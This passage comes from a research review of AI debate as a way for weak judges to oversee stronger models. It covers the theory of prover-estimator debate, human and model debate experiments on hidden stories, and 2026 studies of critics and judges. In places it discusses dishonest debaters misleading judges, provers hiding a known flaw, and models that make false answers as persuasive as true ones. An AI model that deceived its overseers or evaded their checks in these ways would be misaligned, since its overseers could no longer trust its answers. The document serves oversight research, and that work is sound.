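| Alice's argument | What Bob says | Opening reward | Consistency check | Human verdict | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, 100 steps | One step is false, he can't tell which | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True, 8 of 12 papers | The truth | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| True, 8 of 12 papers | The claim is false | 0 | 0 | at least 0.25 | at least 0.25 |
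| True, 100 steps | One step is false, he can't tell which | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For the false argument, Bob gives the conclusion a 0% chance of being true and each step a 99% chance. These probabilities are consistent because his draws always contain one false step. If Alice picks a step and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 when it is false. Since she can't find the error either, her average gain is zero.

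With the papers, Alice keeps her opening reward of 1/16 (0.0625) if Bob is honest. If he denies the claim and keeps his probabilities consistent, his probability for at least one paper must be at least 25 percentage points too low. Alice picks that paper, the judge confirms that it supports the method, and she gains at least 0.25. Bob therefore does better by telling the truth.

In the last row, Alice is right, but Bob can hold her to 0.01, well below the 0.0625 that a stable argument would have earned. A developer who used 0.0625 as the standard for success would reject her correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because they would rather the protocol reject true arguments than accept false ones.

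### What the proof covers

The first half of the main theorem concerns an honest prover. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, she can get an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, however much computing power he has. The second half concerns a dishonest prover and does not require stability. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that needs only moderately more computation than hers and limits her average payoff to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly. In the table's setting, a prover who is right on 80% of questions would average about 0.05, compared with 0.0625 for one who is always right and whose splits are stable.

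The theorem is useful only for small splits, because the bound on the size of Bob's strategy includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, though Bob's reply happens to be simple in the 100-step example. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find one. It constructs the strategy by correcting Bob's probabilities whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, and each correction requires knowing the truth, which would take exponential computation. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy.

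Because Bob's reply also depends on Alice's strategy, the theorem describes a Stackelberg game, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob adapts to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest imitating this in training by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The guarantee for honest answers holds on average over many questions, so a trained prover could still get away with a false answer on some of them.

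Finally, the two debaters need similar knowledge. If Alice secretly knew where the false step was, she could avoid it and gain 0.01 every time, the same as the honest prover earns in the last row. A reader raised this case in response to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which explains the protocol for a wider audience. Irving replied that Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from Bob if he can see her reasoning or context and the two are similar models, but that this fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model.

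### The October 2026 protocol

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 applies to the same stable problems but has simpler rules. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, these weights give him at least a 1-in-ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim.

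Bob therefore only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on its parts, and doesn't have to estimate how likely anything is to be true. Given the 100-step argument and a limit of 4, he works out a sensitivity of 100 and wins without looking at any step, whether or not the argument is true.

This removes two limits of prover-estimator debate. The guarantee now holds for each question instead of on average, so with enough repetitions Bob will almost certainly catch any wrong answer. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer needs a reply tailored to Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they report no training runs.

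The argument must still be stable, and an honest Alice must still be able to answer every subclaim. Li and colleagues proved a limit for any protocol that can learn people's judgements only by asking, and it applies to the 100-step argument too. Even with an honest Bob helping the judge, telling a true version from a false one with 90% reliability takes at least 80 human judgements. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but they do not have one.

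### An attempt to train language models on it

In *When Debate Fails*, a 2026 AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split the claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose one to pursue. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged in place of a human, and the majority result of several checks decided each final claim.

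The prover and the estimator both started from a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Guan and Hou ran up to 100 training iterations, with three debates per claim. They updated the estimator every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared gap between its probability and the right answer (1 for true, 0 for false). They updated the prover every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding subclaims the estimator got wrong and for splits that led to correct answers.

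Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and its Brier score stayed noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. Runs with three- and eight-billion-parameter models went no better, and the larger one took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

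Guan and Hou compare these results with the theory's assumptions. The estimator did not become well calibrated, the splits were unstable because the subclaims often had little to do with the main claim, and the prover did not learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes. The stand-in judge was also noisy, so rewards were only weakly related to correctness. They conclude that the problem is structural and that ordinary training may not find honesty even if it is the best strategy in a game.

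The experiment doesn't show much. On the stated schedule, a run of 100 iterations updates the prover only 20 times, which is too few to show where the incentives would eventually lead. Small models that can't split a question about a story into relevant parts would probably fail at most forms of debate. The paper describes two baselines, direct answering and ordinary debate, but gives no accuracy figures for either. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and did not plant any hidden flaws, so they did not test whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments. They did find that the payoffs mean little unless the prover splits claims sensibly, a practical difficulty that the theorems assume away. They propose first making the stand-in judge's verdicts reliable, then collecting splits from a prover that has had no debate training and keeping only the coherent ones. The estimator would train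 alone on those splits before competing with the prover.

### How common fragile arguments are

If most true conclusions have a stable argument behind them, obfuscation does little harm, because judges can reject fragile arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work doesn't settle whether most true conclusions have such an argument, and the main evidence is still the human debates from 2020.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. The honest arguments were also fragile. The two they published each had around 30 claims, with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a detail to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent claims all have to hold, 90% confidence in the conclusion requires more than 99.6% confidence in each claim. However, they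 had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws in the obfuscated arguments, so some may have been easier to find than the debaters thought.

Barnes has since become less sure how general the problem is. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's article, she says her recipe may not work for every claim, and her honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But she says the new protocol does not solve her original examples, because it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate.

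Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of long arguments that a single hidden error can invalidate. When a debater can write a proof in Lean, software can check every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

Software falls somewhere in between. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a prover that supports its code with many tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. This works for a claim such as "this function usually returns the right result". It works much less well for the password code from the first section, where the claim is that no sequence of requests lets an intruder in. A single exception makes that claim false, and a thousand successful tests could all miss it.

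For other subjects, much depends on whether the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever the basic claims have enough independent evidence. The proof uses a majority vote among the pieces of evidence. But ten papers that rely on the same faulty dataset are little better than one, and a judge who doesn't know the field may not notice that they share it. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That protects against a careless verdict on a step, but the conclusion still depends on that step just as much.

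Later experiments have added little, and Irving thinks they were too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wants studies in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each question, and she would check whether they reach the right answer very reliably, not whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau proposes using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" to test how often stable arguments exist. Only the debaters would be able to see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like for a question like that.

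## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Most debate experiments from 2022 to 2024 used hidden texts from QuALITY, a set of reading questions that Guan and Hou later used to train their small models. The texts are mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. On the hard questions, most people given 45 seconds to search the story chose a wrong answer, while people with unlimited time agreed on the right one. The debate experiments keep two of the answer choices for each question, the right one and a tempting wrong one.

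### Two studies that found no benefit

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reported the earliest result, which was negative, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They paid 14 experienced writers to argue for one answer or the other. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and it was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

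The 194 judges had 90 seconds to read the story, so the text was only partly hidden. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the extracts, and 71.7% when they had both the extracts and the arguments. Adding the arguments to the extracts did not help. Nearly a quarter of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them. Because neither writer had replied to the other, Parrish and colleagues thought debate might need several turns to work.

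They tested this later the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Ten writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts alone, 72.8% after reading the opening arguments, and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments, but these differences were not statistically significant. When wrong answers cost them more pay, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no difference.

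Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the counter-arguments at more than 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85% clearly addressed the opposing argument.

### Student debaters and a judge who never sees the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported the first positive result. This time the judge could not open the story. The debaters wrote their speeches live, and the judge could question them and decide after each round whether to continue. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 of certified quotations from the story. A consultant got twice as much space, to make up for having no opponent.

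| Who argued | Format | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 84% | 2.7 |
| People | Consultancy | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 80% | 4.2 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is only just significant (p = 0.04), and Michael and colleagues added the consultancies several months after the debates had begun. The gap also doesn't contradict the 2022 studies, which compared arguments plus extracts with extracts alone, because Michael and colleagues never showed judges the quotations without the arguments.

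GPT-4 did poorly as both a debater and a consultant. About a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also worse at misleading judges, who reached the right answer in 87% of its dishonest consultancies but only 60% of the human ones.

The scoring rule gives a rough measure of how much each round helped. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Going from 50% to 100% on the right answer adds one bit. Human debates added an average of 0.09 bits per round before the penalty, which was more than the 0.05 deducted. In the other three conditions the gain was 0.01 bits or less, and the average judge would have scored better by assigning 50% to each answer at the start and stopping there.

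### Stronger model debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got models to perform much better. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates had three rounds, and both debaters gave their speeches simultaneously in each. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified. In the main test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

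| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or higher |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The figure for unaided people comes from a separate set of 24 questions, which makes the 28-point gain approximate but cannot explain a gain that large. Human judges with debate came close to the accuracy of people who had read the story. Their confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence made up 65% of the total and were right 94% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds did not change the judges' accuracy.

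Khan and colleagues also compared debaters of different skill. As debaters became more persuasive, a model judge's verdicts became more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. More persuasive consultants, however, made the verdicts less accurate. This supports the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for these stories and for models already trained to be honest.

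### Training debaters on the stories

Choosing the best of 16 speeches only imitates training. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) had already trained versions of Claude 2 to debate using reinforcement learning. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because models ignored their opponents and became incoherent over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore used a single round in which neither debater saw the other's argument. Each debater's reward was the judge's preference for its answer over its opponent's.

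The judge trained at the same time as the debaters, on questions with known answers. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The improvement came from the judge. Training also made the debaters more convincing, but stronger debaters did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael tuned a GPT-4-Turbo judge on earlier human verdicts, then kept it fixed while they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate in two rounds. The model wrote two speeches at each turn, and training favoured the one that made the judge more confident in the model's side. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the reward did not depend on which answer was right.

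After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Consultants trained in a similar way tended to quote less, and training them did not make judges more accurate. So competition seems to have taught the debaters to supply more evidence. However, the judge was a far more capable model than the debaters, whose only advantage was access to the story.

### The same method without a hidden text

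In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran debates on nine sets of questions, most of which had no text hidden from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides over three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Each set contributed 128 questions, each with two possible answers.

| Kind of question | Content | Debate compared with the judge alone |
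|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY stories, encyclopedia articles, expert explanations of science answers | More accurate, except for Gemma 7B, which did no better |
| Visible problem | School mathematics solved in code, logic puzzles, exam questions, common misconceptions, graduate-level science | GPT-3.5 more accurate, Gemini 1.0 Pro about the same, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate |
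| Visible problem with images | College-level questions, judged only by Gemini 1.5 Pro | No clear difference |

On the hidden texts, the QuALITY result held for new material and new models, though every judge did even better when it could read the article. On the visible problems, most of the advantage disappeared. GPT-3.5's gain was significant (p = 0.037), but with this many comparisons, one such result could be chance. Khan and colleagues had found similar results in earlier trials. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse than a single model answering directly on nine of ten standard tests. Claude 2 also gained nothing from judging debates between GPT-4 models.

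Debate still beat consultancy on nearly every task. Judges were also more accurate with stronger debaters, but the gain was smaller than on the QuALITY stories. Kenton and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the judge models were trained far more on answering questions than on judging arguments.

### What a verified quotation gives the judge

A verified quotation is known to be in the story, so a judge who has never seen the story can learn a fact from the quotation without trusting the debater who supplied it. In mathematics or logic, the judge already has all the facts, so the debaters can only offer reasoning, which a weak judge is bad at checking.

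Kenton and colleagues closely read a set of mistaken verdicts, 12 of which came from logic puzzles. In 11 of those 12, the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use this criticism, which is little help to a judge who can't tell that it is right.

Khan and colleagues measured the effects of quotations and arguments separately on QuALITY. Model judges were most accurate when the debaters could only present quotations, less accurate when they also argued, and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments gave the debater with the wrong answer a chance to explain the evidence away. Human judges in the 2022 study had shown a similar but smaller drop when they read arguments as well as extracts. Of the 16 human judges in the 2024 study who completed a survey, 81% said they relied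 mostly on the quotations.

Quotations also cannot prove that something is absent from a text. In the two-turn study, one question was what an alien ship is most concerned about. The right answer is delivering its human passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the humans arrived damaged. The writer defending the right answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. That settles the question, but a judge without the story would have to trust the debater. Of the wrong debate verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined, 26% involved an answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

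Judges' high accuracy on stories they cannot read is weak evidence that debate would help a reviewer who can already see all of the password code. It is stronger evidence that debate would help when the judge lacks time to read the sources, such as when checking a summary of several thousand documents, provided software can confirm the quotations.

### The objection to consultancy

Much of the case for debate in these studies is that judges score higher with it than with consultancy. But consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, because a judge who always believes the consultant scores only 50%.

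Models tend to believe whoever is talking to them. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the model judge used by Khan and colleagues sided with the consultant around 90% of the time. If half the consultants are honest, a judge that does this can be right at most 60% of the time. Out of 100 consultancies, it would accept all 50 honest ones and correctly reject ten dishonest ones. The judge's actual accuracy was 54%. Much of debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with this judge may therefore come from its tendency to agree with a lone speaker, since in a debate it can't agree with both sides.

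Actual assistants don't defend a wrong answer half the time. If a model is right on 80 questions out of 100 and argues for what it believes, a judge who always agrees scores 80%. Kenton and colleagues compared this fairer version, called open consultancy, with open debate, in which one debater also defends the model's own answer. Judges who could not read the text were more accurate with the consultant than with the debate. On problems the judges could see, the two were about equally accurate, so debate no longer led in either case.

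But consultants who had chosen the wrong answer convinced the judges about as easily as those who had chosen the right one. In open debate, the judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones. That may be preferable for training, where false positives do more harm than false negatives.

The worst case that Michael and colleagues had in mind is a model that has learned to make true and false answers sound equally good. The forced version is still a fair test of whether an opponent protects the judge from such a model, but it is a poor estimate of how much debate would add to ordinary use of a model that is usually right.

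Arnesen and colleagues built better comparisons by giving the judge both sides without letting them interact.

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, on a randomly assigned side | 68% |
| Two consultants judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side, neither having seen the other's speeches | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate come from hearing both sides. The other two could come from the debaters answering each other, but they may instead come from a difference in training, since the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not.

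### Whether extra rounds helped

Several of these studies compared debates of different lengths.

| Study | Judges | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People | Before and after counter-arguments | 72.8%, then 72.2% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | One to six rounds | Best after one or two rounds |
| Arnesen and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, tuned on human verdicts | One round or two | About equal |
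| Kenton and colleagues | Models | One round or three | No significant difference |

In the six-round test, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed roughly the same, while GPT-3.5's fell significantly after the second round. Khan and colleagues infer that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on, partly because the honest debater fails to find the best quotations. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated individual speeches, those for the wrong answer became less convincing with each round, which makes this inference less certain. The team used three rounds anyway, so that debaters could criticise in the second and defend themselves in the third.

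The evidence in favour of longer debates comes from studies with human judges. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in the student debates came after a single round, before either side had been able to expose the other's lies. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for at least one more round. That is sensible, but there were only about two dozen wrong verdicts and the judges chose when to stop, so nobody knows how many of the single-round errors another round would have corrected. Of the 16 judges surveyed in the 2024 study, none usually decided after the first round and 44% wanted more than three, but no one tested whether extra rounds would have improved their verdicts.

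Rebuttals may also add little in debates about these stories. Kenton and colleagues point out that exposing an opponent's mistakes gives no advantage if the opening speeches already contain the decisive quotations. However, they found no benefit from extra rounds on problems the judge could see either. Unlike the 1,024-step dispute, none of these experiments made the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single claim. The judges read whole transcripts, so each round gave them more to weigh without narrowing the question.

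### What later work has kept

All the models in these experiments, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, are far less capable than current ones, and some of the failures were due to the models' limitations rather than to the debate method. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4 lacked the knowledge to argue persuasively about graduate-level science questions. On mathematics and exam questions, a model assigned the wrong answer often conceded. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to what debate between current models would achieve.

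The finding on extra rounds has held up better, and it agrees with the tests on code and logic in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The lack of a clear gain on problems the judge can see seems less certain, since Elasky and colleagues reported in 2026 that debate does help weak judges reward stronger models. In his talk, Michael pointed out a larger gap, which is that these studies had improved the judge's accuracy, while the goal was to improve the trained model's. Researchers began to test that directly in the training runs of 2026.

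## Model judges that see the whole problem

In 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate did not consistently help model judges that could see the whole problem. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges were usually less accurate with debate than with consultancy. In May 2026, the same two researchers and Naman Goyal found large gains, but only for some pairs of models.

### Two wrong debaters

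In the February study, the smaller GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini's debates, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B's. The tasks included Python programming problems with automatic tests and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver works out from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns one grid into the other, then applies it to a new grid.

In one format, two proposers each wrote a solution and defended it for two rounds. In the other, a critic discussed a single proposer's solution. The judge ruled on each solution separately, so it could accept both or reject both. Elasky and Nakasako also compared ordinary speeches with speeches chosen as the best of four attempts, which made 16 conditions.

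Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of these conditions, tied in four and did better in one. Judges who saw the solutions but no speeches matched or beat both methods in nearly every condition. Judges benefited from seeing a stronger model's answer, but not from the model's arguments for it.

The damage was greatest when two GPT-5-mini proposers debated programming problems. The judge accepted 30% of the wrong solutions when it saw no speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when a judge sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections, it concludes that one of them must be right. Two-proposer debate changed 21% of the verdicts that the judge gave without speeches, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. Debate therefore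 made about 16 of every 100 verdicts worse, while consultancy changed fewer than five.

Debate won only once, on ARC-AGI, with a single GPT-5-mini proposer and the best of four speeches. Choosing among four attempts raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% in debate but lowered it from 78.0% to 75.0% in consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako take this as a hint that training could make debaters more useful, though the same selection slightly favoured consultancy on the programming problems.

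### Faulty tests behind some of the errors

In their May paper, Elasky and colleagues blame the 90% figure on faults in the programming tasks. One task was to write code that lists a series of dates, including both the start date and the end date. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' code correctly returned ten dates. The judge accepted both solutions, but the test only passed code that returned nine, so the experiment recorded two false positives. Another test required three files in one folder to have the same name, which no file system allows.

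The February team had repaired some of these faults after finding 171 tasks with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions. A more thorough review for the May paper flagged 646 of the original 1,140 tasks, so many faults had probably remained. These were probably concentrated in the cases that matter most here, because both GPT-5-mini proposers passed the tests in 82% of rounds, and the few tasks that a capable model "fails" are likely to include a large share of the faulty ones.

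This could reverse the meaning of the result. If many of the rejected solutions were right, the debaters had persuaded the judge of the truth, and the judge in consultancy was too sceptical. But Elasky and colleagues do not report repeating the February debates on the corrected tasks, so nobody knows how much of the 90% was real error. Faulty programming tests also can't explain the ARC-AGI results, where debate failed to beat consultancy in seven of eight conditions.

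### Gains on three of five pairings

For the May study, the team dropped the two-proposer format. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, debaters have no reason to engage with each other if the judge scores each one only on its own answer. In the new format, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic examines the solution and records whether it agrees and why. Two rounds of speeches follow. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI.

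The main measure was macro-F1. If a and b are the right answers accepted and rejected, and c and d the wrong ones, it is the average of

2a / (2a + b + c) and 2d / (2d + b + c).

If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378, because its F1 on wrong answers is zero.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) |
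|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings. In the other two, the study was large enough to detect only gains of about three to five points or more, so a smaller benefit is still possible. Extra computation does not seem to explain the gains. When Elasky and colleagues gave each judge two independent consultants on the Qwen code pairings, the larger judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one got worse.

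A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to the use of macro-F1 in a comment on the post. Macro-F1 favours a judge who accepts and rejects in more equal numbers, and consultancy makes judges accept more, so debate could score higher even if both judges were guessing. The team replied that, by their calculation for the large Qwen pairing, judges who guessed at random but accepted as often as the real ones would differ by only about one point in macro-F1. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings.

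### Which errors the critic prevents

Elasky and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to fewer false positives. They report errors as a share of all verdicts. The table converts these figures to the approximate share of wrong answers accepted, and adds how often the critic endorsed a wrong answer.

| Pairing | Judge sees answer only | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
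| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 65% | 61% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 36% | 49% | 22% | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles | 40% | 70% | 47% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 40% | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 33% | 38% | 43% | 37% |

In all three successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong answers after debate than after consultancy. With the Opus critic, however, the judge accepted slightly more wrong answers after debate than when it saw only the answer. Working alone, that judge rejected about 35% of the right answers because it often inferred the wrong rule for a puzzle. After debate, it rejected only about 1% of them. A developer who worries mainly about rewarding wrong answers would therefore gain less from the Opus critic than the headline figure suggests.

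### What separated the pairings

Models are often better at checking answers than at finding them. This was true of every debater in the study, but it wasn't enough to make all five critics helpful. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic also has to classify answers better than the judge does alone. The gpt-oss critic endorsed 53% of the wrong solutions, while its judge accepted only 40% without help, so following the critic was unlikely to make that judge stricter. On macro-F1, which also counts mistakes about right answers, that critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic in the small Qwen pairing was less than a point better than its judge. The critics in the other three pairings had a clear advantage.

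The judge also has to check the critique. Another copy of Claude Opus measured this by reading samples of the transcripts and noting whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code on an example. In the successful pairings, judges had done such work in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but 31% after debate. With a critic present, it tended to summarise what each side had claimed and choose between them. For the small Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67% after consultancy to 53% after debate.

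The critic's advantage is the better supported of the two conditions. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the study can't show what happens when a good critic is paired with a judge that doesn't check, or the reverse. The checking rates also depend on a single model reviewer, and the team had not yet compared its labels with a person's.

Other results suggest that even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic's opinion. Their macro-F1 after debate was within three points of the critic's. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the large Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain some of the drop. Still, the post concludes that much of the judging is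 likely "just rubber stamping", even though the prompts told the judge to verify the solution itself.

If so, the judge adds little while the critic is honest, since a developer could use the critic's vote instead. The judge is meant for cases where the critic has a reason to mislead, and this study did not include any. The researcher who questioned macro-F1 thought the setup was closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer. The team accepted that the setup was not adversarial and said it wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial versions in training.

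### A critique that changed the verdict

One of the Opus puzzles shows that a critique can help even when the critic reaches the wrong conclusion. In each of the five examples, a smaller two-colour grid becomes a 20-by-20 grid with the original somewhere inside it. For a new 10-by-10 grid, the proposer's answer was wrong in 165 of the 400 cells. After consultancy, the judge accepted this answer, having checked only cells that the proposer had already compared with the small grid.

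Before taking a side, the critic noticed that the proposer had put a full copy of the small grid in the bottom-right quarter as well as the top-left. In the example with a grid of the same size, the bottom-right quarter looked different. But another example had the small grid at the bottom right, so the critic decided that the position varies. It dropped the objection and agreed with the proposer, and both sides supported the answer in both rounds of speeches.

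The judge could still read the critic's notes. It compared the bottom-right quarter with the small grid, confirmed that they matched, and went back to the examples, where it found only one copy in each large grid. It rejected the answer with 70% confidence and marked the critic wrong as well. A single case can't prove that the notes caused the rejection, since the judge might have checked that quarter anyway on another attempt, but the later speeches gave it no reason to reject the answer.

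Elasky and colleagues describe a second success, on a programming task about building a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's code accepted anything from n upwards. In the full transcript, the critic first declared the code correct. While preparing its first speech, it worked out the true minimum and concluded that the code might fail, but it kept defending the code because its instructions forbade it to change position. The judge then found the error by testing the case of three points and a total of 3, which is impossible. The paper's summary credits the critic with finding the error.

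Their main example of a failure is also doubtful. They write that the judge imagined a special case for the input zero, but the code in the full transcript contains it. The critic was attacking a formula that the proposer had not used. The judge was right to reject that criticism, though it still accepted a wrong solution. If summaries of chosen examples can be this inaccurate, a human should review the checking rates before anyone relies on them.

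### Removing the rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues tested what the later speeches contributed by giving the judge only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening assessment. The scores below come from the June version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which added mathematics.

| Task | Pairing | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
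| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
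| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

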